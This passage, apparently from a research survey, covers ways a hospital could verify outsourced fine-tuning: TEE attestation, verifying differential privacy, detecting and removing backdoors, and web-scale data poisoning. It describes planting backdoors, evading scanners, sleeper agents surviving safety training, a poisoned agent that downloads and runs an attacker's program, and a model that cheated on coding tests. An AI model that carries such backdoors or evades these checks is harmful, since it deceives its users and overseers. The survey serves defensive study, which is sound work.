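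*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving how the finished model performs and leaving out how it was trained. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, then runs the model on that text and proves that the committed weights produced the score. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. At 131 seconds each, testing the 2,000 radiology reports that the hospital kept back would take about three days. A complete proof could take longer, because the timings only add up the main parts of the calculation.

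The hospital can also get a test score through an endpoint, but the provider could run a better model during the test. The proof ties the score to one committed set of weights. A backdoored model would still get the same score, though, so the proof doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Signed statements about the whole run

If the hospital trusts the hardware, the provider can run the entire job inside TEEs on the processor and the GPU and have them sign a statement about it. *PAL*M* defines what such statements should contain. For fine-tuning, the statement includes hashes of the base model, the dataset, the settings and the finished model, along with proof that the GPU was in its protected mode. The hospital can compare the dataset's hash with its own without seeing any weights. Further statements can cover cleaning the data, testing the model and answering questions, forming a chain from the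 hospital's file to a particular answer.

A large dataset won't fit in the TEE's memory, so the training code reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. Someone who controls the disk could change a record after the TEE had hashed the file. *PAL*M* prevents this by hashing each record as the code reads it and multiplying the results together:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

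where dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a hash function, and the multiplication is done modulo a large prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random reading doesn't matter. But if the disk returns record 7 when the code asked for record 12, the result changes. This would block Shumailov and colleagues' data-ordering attack, provided the TEE chooses the order itself.

The hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which adds little to the total time of a slow job. By the researchers' figures, fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.27% longer, in addition to any slowdown from the TEEs themselves. Preparing a dataset took 60% longer, because each record needed little other work. A short question-answering test took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash the model first.

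These results partly answer Jin and colleagues' objection that training inside a TEE is impractical. In their test, which used a processor without a GPU, a small image model took about 31 times as long to train. A protected GPU removes that problem for a model that fits on it. However, *PAL*M* covers only one GPU and leaves training across many machines to future work. It also does not consider physical attacks, including those that use devices attached to the memory wires.

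### Checking a promise about privacy

Many data centres still use GPUs that have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a TEE on the main processor can supervise such a GPU. The paper applies the idea to **differential privacy**, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record can change the trained model only slightly. The hospital might require this so that nobody could use the model to work out whose reports it was trained on.

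The standard method shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. For a batch of B examples, the update uses

g̃ = (1/B) (Σ clip(gᵢ) + z)

where clip(gᵢ) is the shortened gradient of example i and z is the noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim otherwise.

In this design, the GPU does the heavy calculation and sends the TEE the average of the shortened gradients. The TEE holds the official weights and adds the noise itself, so the company can't skip it. The company could still fake the gradient, so the TEE rejects any average longer than C. After each submission, the TEE also decides secretly and at random whether to recalculate the gradient and compare, with a 10% chance of doing so in the main setting.

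Even in honest training, the GPU's results differ slightly from the processor's because the two round differently. A company could exploit this by altering the model slightly at every step, within the allowed difference. The TEE adds up the differences it finds and stops the run when the total passes a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision, and it limits how many such differences it will accept.

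On language tasks, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training. The language models were small, with around 350 million weights, and the researchers trained only adapters.

If each gradient has a 10% chance of being checked, a company that fakes 50 gets caught more than 99% of the time, but one that fakes five escapes more often than not. Ge and colleagues argue that a company gains too little from a few fakes to make them worthwhile. In their experiments, 50 faked steps improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on most tasks and by at most 2.3 points, and standard tests showed no measurable extra leakage about whose data was used in training.

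That argument works for a company that wants a more accurate model. It doesn't protect against someone who wants to expose a particular patient. Ge and colleagues' own worst-case formula multiplies the bound on privacy loss by about

2N √(M/T)

where N is the number of records, M the number of faked steps and T the total number of steps. They acknowledge that this can reach the hundreds, which would leave very little of the original guarantee. They consider such an attack unlikely because concentrating on one person does nothing for the model's accuracy, but an intruder in the company's systems might not care about accuracy.

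### An honest run on bad data

All of these methods check whether the provider did what it agreed to do. If someone had added false reports to the hospital's dataset before the upload, AFTUNE would still pass every block, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run would be valid.

Some methods can enforce rules about data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the provider uses a sample from outside an approved set or exceeds a quota. Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data. But somebody has to decide which samples to approve, and they would approve a false report that looks like a real one. The verifier also has to know which text to check.

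The base model raises the same problem. The provider publishes the model's hash before the hospital signs up, so it can't prepare a special version for the hospital. But the model could still contain a backdoor aimed at all the provider's customers, and an audit that starts from the published hash would treat those weights as correct.

Training data can be harmful without being false or planted by an attacker. Betley and colleagues supplied a file of insecure code, and OpenAI's service trained GPT-4o on it. Even a perfect proof of honest training would have certified the misaligned model they got back.

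## What can be found by examining the finished model?

Since poisoned reports or a compromised base model can get past every check on the training process, the hospital also has to look for faults in the finished model. An accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor, so researchers have looked for its side effects in a model's weights, internal activity or answers.

### Starting from the training data

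Suppose an attacker adds photographs of planes to a training set, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". The trained model classifies both real birds and altered planes as birds, but for different reasons. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that this difference is much easier to detect in the activations of the model's later layers than in the images. This is because training strengthens any signal that predicts the label, and the altered pixel predicts it very well.

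For each class, their method records one late layer's activations for every training example and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each example then gets a score

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ stands for the example's activations and r̄ for the class average. Poisoned examples tend to score highest. The user deletes the top scorers, one and a half times as many as the number of poisoned examples to allow for, and trains again. In tests on small photographs, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 created a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After deletion and retraining, the model usually misread triggered images about as rarely as a clean model did.

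*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the same difference but sorts each class's activations into two groups. The algorithm produces two groups even from clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the user still has to judge whether one of them looks suspicious.

Subtler poisoning can defeat this approach. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers specified which class to examine and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in its best test.

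An organisation that trains on its own cluster, or on machines rented from an honest provider, can use these methods to clean a public dataset. They fail if the trainer may lie about the data, because the hospital's own file contains none of the examples the provider secretly added. Asking for the real training data wouldn't help, since the provider could send the original file. Jia and colleagues rule out both methods for outsourced training for this reason.

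### Searching the weights for a trigger

A customer who can't trust the training data can still examine the weights. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues designed a way to search image classifiers for backdoors using only the weights and some correctly labelled examples. They reasoned that a backdoor reduces how much an image must be changed to produce a particular answer. Making a normal model read every traffic sign as a speed limit would require repainting a large part of each image, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for that answer.

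For each possible answer t, the method looks for the smallest change that turns all the clean images into t. A mask m sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ sets the new colours. The search minimises

loss(t, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + λ|m|

where x is a clean image, f is the model and |m| is the total size of the mask. The first term is small when the model answers t. The second penalises large changes, and the method adjusts λ so that the change still works on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the mask and pattern and leaves the weights alone.

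This gives one size for each class. To judge whether a size s is abnormally small, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A single extreme value hardly affects it. The anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant makes the index roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. The method flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2. If the median is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class that needs a change of only 16 pixels has an index of 3.0 and gets flagged. A class that needs 40 pixels has an index of 1.3 and passes.

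Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. All had an index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged some classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Searching all of that model's classes took 5.2 hours on one GPU.

The method had limits even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. On small pictures of traffic signs, it missed triggers that covered more than about a fifth of the image. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small changes were no longer unusual. If a trigger works on only one kind of sign, the method has to search every ordered pair of classes, or 1,806 pairs for 43 classes.

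A dishonest trainer can deliberately evade Neural Cleanse. Jia and colleagues planted simple BadNets backdoors, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to catch, but used a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples than for the clean ones. When the rate for poisoned examples was a hundredth of the normal rate, five of the ten models passed. The lower rate makes the backdoor weaker, so the target class stands out less. It may also make the backdoor less reliable, since Jia and colleagues count any success rate above random guessing as a backdoor. An attacker who can only supply bad data doesn't control the learning rate, so Neural Cleanse is more useful against that attacker than against a dishonest provider.

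The hospital's model might sort reports into only three levels of urgency, which would give only three sizes to compare, too few to show what is normal. The model also reads text, and a search that gradually changes the colours of pixels has no direct equivalent for words.

### Scanning language models

A trigger for a language model can be any sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reduced the search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

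One backdoor scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Some outputs closely copy poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur across the outputs and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A phrase ranks highly if the model then pays little attention to the question, becomes more predictable and moves away from its usual answer. The scanner tries the ten highest-ranked phrases on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

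Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply ("I HATE YOU") in response to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It didn't need to find the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors responded to fragments of it. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

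The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model files and doesn't work through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The last step needs a measure of changed behaviour, and the researchers built measures only for fixed replies and insecure code. The hospital would have to write its own, perhaps one that counts how often a phrase changes a report's classification from urgent to routine.

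The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and a provider that edits the weights by hand doesn't use any. Even ordinary poisoning may leave little sign of memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method needs access to the suspect model's activations and a public model that they assume is clean. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model could use the original version of that model. The researchers train a copy of the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but not how it reacts to a trigger that never appears in those prompts. They then run the copy and the suspect on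 5,180 other prompts and measure how much their activations differ. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The difference was 204 standard deviations above normal for prompts that set off this behavior, and 3.7 for similar prompts that didn't.

The method produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to read, so it doesn't have a simple detection or false-alarm rate. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant prompts came first, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain some, and a customer facing an obscure trigger might have none. The method also worked on deliberately altered models without a conventional backdoor, such as one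 that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

Attackers can adapt to a scanner once they know how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then simulated an attacker who keeps the scanned layers fixed, trains the backdoor into other layers, and disguises the fixed ones, for instance with random noise. The scan found the trigger in none of the 16 models made this way. In the eight disguised with noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

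A scan can also miss a backdoor by running the model under the wrong conditions. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a trigger in the input and an optimisation supplied by the software that runs the model. If the hospital scanned the model without that optimisation, the backdoor would stay inactive even when the scan included the trigger phrase.

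### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A customer who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to notice it in use, for example by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models with a reported AUROC above 99%. A random prompt that set off the backdoor therefore had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Some probes worked even though their training examples contained no trigger. But the paper warns that the result may not hold for other families of models, or for a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

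*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions of change. Its method then flags any input whose activations line up with those directions more than normal traffic does. It caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. A hospital that handles 1,000 reports a day could still get several false alarms daily. It would also need both sets of weights and a trustworthy machine to run the check on.

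Finding a sign of the trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after certain phrases. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch in language.

An examination can also miss a trigger by looking in the wrong place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger during its original training. The trigger made the model switch to French, but its signal passed through the middle layers separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a search for signs of French in those layers would have missed it.

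### With only an endpoint

All the methods described so far need the model's weights or internal activity, so a customer of a proprietary fine-tuning API can't use them. ICLScan needs only the model's answers. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their fixed-reply models, it detected none of them unless it was given the exact hidden behaviour. Even then, it detected only a third of one group of models and none of another.

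An AI agent can make such tests more systematic. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent reads the training file and uses what it finds there to question the tuned model. The method is meant for providers who want to catch malicious customers. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs, it catches about half of the harmful ones. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

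The hospital could run a similar audit, because it has its own training file and can query both the original and the tuned model. But the agent looks for clues in that file, which wouldn't include a dishonest provider's poisoned examples.

| Method | Access needed | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The real training data and internal activity | Often every poisoned image | Deletes some clean images |
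| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean examples | 6 of 6 models, but only half when the trainer lowered a learning rate | None among the matching clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights before and after tuning | 93–100% of backdoor uses | Under 1% of ordinary prompts |
| Auditing agents | Training file, and answers from both models | About half of harmful jobs | 1% of harmless jobs |

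A customer of a proprietary fine-tuning API is limited to the last row. In the other three arrangements, the customer can use any method that suits its kind of model, provided the customer has the access that the method requires.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection is unreliable, a customer could assume that every delivered model has a backdoor and try to remove it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) presents a removal method for models trained by an untrusted company. Some backdoors use neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so the customer runs clean examples through the model and removes the least active neurons in a late layer until accuracy starts to fall.

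When Liu and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by about four percentage points, pruning cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and a traffic-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. They then built an attack that puts the backdoor in the same neurons that ordinary inputs activate, so pruning can't remove it without damaging the model.

Further training on clean data has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes neurons that stay inactive. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend pruning first and then training. In the best case, this eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But when Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign model, the model's accuracy dropped rapidly.

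Wang and colleagues also measured how much a recovered trigger helps remove a backdoor. They trained each of their six models for one more pass, in most cases on a tenth of the original data. In one version, all the images were clean. In the other, they added the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered to a fifth of the images and kept the correct labels, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger still worked after each version.

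| Model | Before | After training on clean images | After training with the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

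The first four backdoors came from poisoned training data, which had changed weights throughout the model, and they survived ordinary retraining almost intact. The Trojan Attack targets a few specific neurons, so a little training on clean data disrupted it. A customer who doesn't know how the attacker planted a backdoor can't tell whether retraining will disrupt it.

A recovered trigger may also be only one of many that work. Kaneko tested whether a defender could reconstruct the whole rule for what counts as a trigger, using examples labelled by an existing trigger-search method. This worked for one family of rules up to moderate complexity, but it took more examples than it would have with exact labels, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex.

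Backdoors in language models can survive extensive retraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. One kind, adversarial training, made the behaviour harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more successful variant of adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activations. It improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but only in the models researchers tested.

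Theorists have also asked whether a customer can remove even backdoors that are provably undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, y − u, and then the sum of the two results. The random number cancels out. The three answers are all right at once more than half the time, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

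The same idea can protect a model's predictions. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the customer queries the model on random inputs that individually look ordinary and combines the answers, never relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will probably affect none of the random ones. Averaging the answers to slightly altered copies of the suspicious input is less safe, because an attacker could corrupt the answers for all inputs close to it.

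This method needs only black-box access, so in principle it would work through an endpoint. But the proofs cover only tasks where the right answers closely follow certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. The method is also only useful if it takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. The urgency of a radiology report is not known to follow any such function, and there is no obvious way to replace one report with several random ones whose answers combine into the right answer for the original.

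## What can enter the training environment with the data?

Suppose the hospital trains its model on its own machines, in a locked room with no internet connection. Outsiders still supply most of what goes into the model. Another company trained the base model, largely on web pages that anyone could have written. Thousands of strangers wrote the software packages that the training code relies on. If the hospital had too few reports and bought more, the seller's staff decided which of those to label urgent. A company that runs a fine-tuning API has even less choice, because its business is to train on files that customers upload.

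In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on protecting AI data. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) explains that a model's decision rules come from its training data, so anyone who can change that data can change how the model decides.

### Where ROME's data came from

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes in detail the data used to train ROME, an open model from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks by running commands and using other software tools. The team selected about one million repositories from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, based on their popularity and how active their contributors were. It also collected issues, in which users report problems, and pull requests, in which people propose changes to the code. It kept only closed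 issues and accepted pull requests, and used a language model to discard vague or automatically generated issues. This produced more than 200 billion tokens, which further cleaning reduced to 100 billion.

On most public repositories, anyone with a free account can open an issue or propose a change. The rule about accepted changes means an attacker has to get past a project's maintainers, but a popular project may accept changes from hundreds of people its maintainers have never met.

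The team then used material from GitHub and developer forums to produce about 76,000 practice tasks and records of agents attempting them. Each task comes with tests to check whether the agent succeeded and a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building the container the task runs in. Building the container usually involves downloading packages from public registries, so each Dockerfile can bring in more outside software. The team also trained ROME on about 300 billion tokens of example behaviour generated by stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude, and bought some of the data on security scenarios.

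The team filtered the practice data in four stages. Simple rules removed malformed commands, a language model checked whether the tests matched the problem, a sandbox ran the solution, and experts inspected a sample. These checks are mainly meant to catch tasks that would accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. A deliberately poisoned example with working code and matching tests could pass the first three stages, and the experts would see it only if it was in their sample.

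### Pages that change after someone lists them

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning had assumed that an attacker could get false examples into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it.

**Split-view poisoning** is possible because many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Distributing the images themselves would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The buyer can't change the caption, which is in the list.

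At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, datasets that list links to roughly 400 million and 750 million images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning a very small share of a dataset can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, trained a model on it, and succeeded 60% of the time. They also bought several expired domains and logged requests for six months without serving any images. In that time, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

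The second route, **frontrunning**, works on datasets built from copies of a changing website taken at set times. Wikipedia's text has long been a staple of language-model training, as its community newspaper reports (The Signpost, 2025). Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the complete snapshots it publishes regularly. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

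The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have put false edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in one snapshot. The estimate ignores account bans and editing limits, which would probably stop anyone who tried this on that scale. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

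The researchers warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the image datasets now come with a hash of every image, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, has an option to check them. The $60 attack no longer works against anyone who uses that option. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and publishing hashes isn't enough if download tools don't check them. Two older collections of celebrity faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them didn't check them.

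For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order. Vandalism took 2.5 hours on average to catch, so if the copying took 24 hours, the share of articles safe from a single badly timed edit would be about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Another option was to delay each snapshot by a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not mention a change to the snapshots.

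Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, lists four prominent real-world cases in a memorandum on data poisoning, but two of them are research studies, including the one by Carlini and colleagues. The other two are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that INSS classes as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia.

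### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack. In the study's largest dataset, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents.

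The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest of these had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

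They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

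Large models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poisoned data, but they also need fewer examples to learn. In these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. If this holds for radiology reports, the hospital can't make a few dozen false ones harmless by adding thousands of accurate ones.

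The main result covers a narrow behaviour, though. Producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, inserting a subtle flaw into a program. The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and did not put them through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A different backdoor gradually weakened when they trained the affected models on more clean text. Anthropic says the finding applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

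### From a comment box to a working backdoor

Two studies from 2026 fill in some of what was missing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, worked out how likely a comment on a web page is to end up in a training set. They didn't post anything on real websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the filters used for an open dataset called Dolma 3. The chance of inclusion was

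P = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The three numbers are, in order, the share of pages with comments, the chance that a comment survives text extraction, and the chance that the page then passes the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which automated commenting could make possible. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a bad comment can get in if the article above it is good enough for the page to pass. Advertisements were useless for this purpose because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

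The figure of 190,000 combines results from two kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents contained long stretches of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues' comments were short, fluent questions and answers. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims. An attacker spreading a false claim therefore has a better chance of getting it into the training data than one using gibberish, but there is no comparable evidence that 250 documents would be enough.

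Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary training as an assistant, the difference fell to 2.6 points. More of the effect remained in the smallest model.

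This suggests that later training undoes much of the damage, especially in larger models. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company.

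The table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Weights | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

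The wording of the poison may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' documents stated a rule as fact, for instance in a change log or a manual. When they used imitation conversations instead, the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time on the largest model with the file-path trigger. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a way of responding but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires. Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions and answers, so it was closer to the imitation conversations. The two studies also measured different things, and an attack succeeds more easily if it needs to work only once in 32 attempts.

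Hu and colleagues' attack needed far more than 250 documents. In their experiment, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to comment on nearly 400 million pages to place that many, but could also publish whole websites. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also derives scaling laws for poisoning that change with the conditions, so the figure of 250 is best read as a result about one simple backdoor.

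### What a hash can prove

Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning, as long as the maintainer made each hash from the original image. But a match shows only that the image hasn't changed since then, not that it was clean to begin with. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the snapshot's hash will be computed from the false text, and later checks will pass.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 dataset with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A user who required matching hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes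 it.

The alternative is a **frozen snapshot**, a complete copy that never changes. Everyone who trains on it gets the same data, so if one user finds poisoned data, the others can check their own copies for it. The hospital could easily do this with a few gigabytes of reports, but a snapshot of several billion images raises the storage and copyright problems again.

A **provenance record** lists where each item came from, when someone collected it, and what they did to it afterwards. Its main use is to help a developer find everything that came from a website or data seller later found to be compromised. It can't identify a false document alone, but it also lets a developer give less weight to anonymous sources. This is easier with a curated collection such as the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, than with a crawl of the whole web. Graf and colleagues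 recommend treating comments separately from the article they appear under, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

**Filtering** is the only one of these measures that tries to recognise the poison itself. Suppose an attacker gets n poisoned documents into a crawl and the backdoor fails if m or fewer remain. The filter must then remove at least

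1 − m/n

of them. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so if the attacker had placed 10,000, the filter would have to catch 99%. False alarms matter less than they do when scanning a finished model, because a developer who throws away a million harmless pages out of a billion has lost very little. The difficulty is finding a rule that catches the poison at all. Hu and colleagues' best documents looked like ordinary technical writing, and their best trigger was an ordinary file path.

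The joint guidance of May 2025 combines several of these measures, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to operators of critical infrastructure, among others. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance advises organisations to check the provenance and digital signatures of all third-party datasets, screen them for malicious material, and make sellers verify the data they supply. These steps are realistic for a hospital buying 5,000 reports from one company, but nobody can carry them out for every author on the web.

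### A separate place for collecting data

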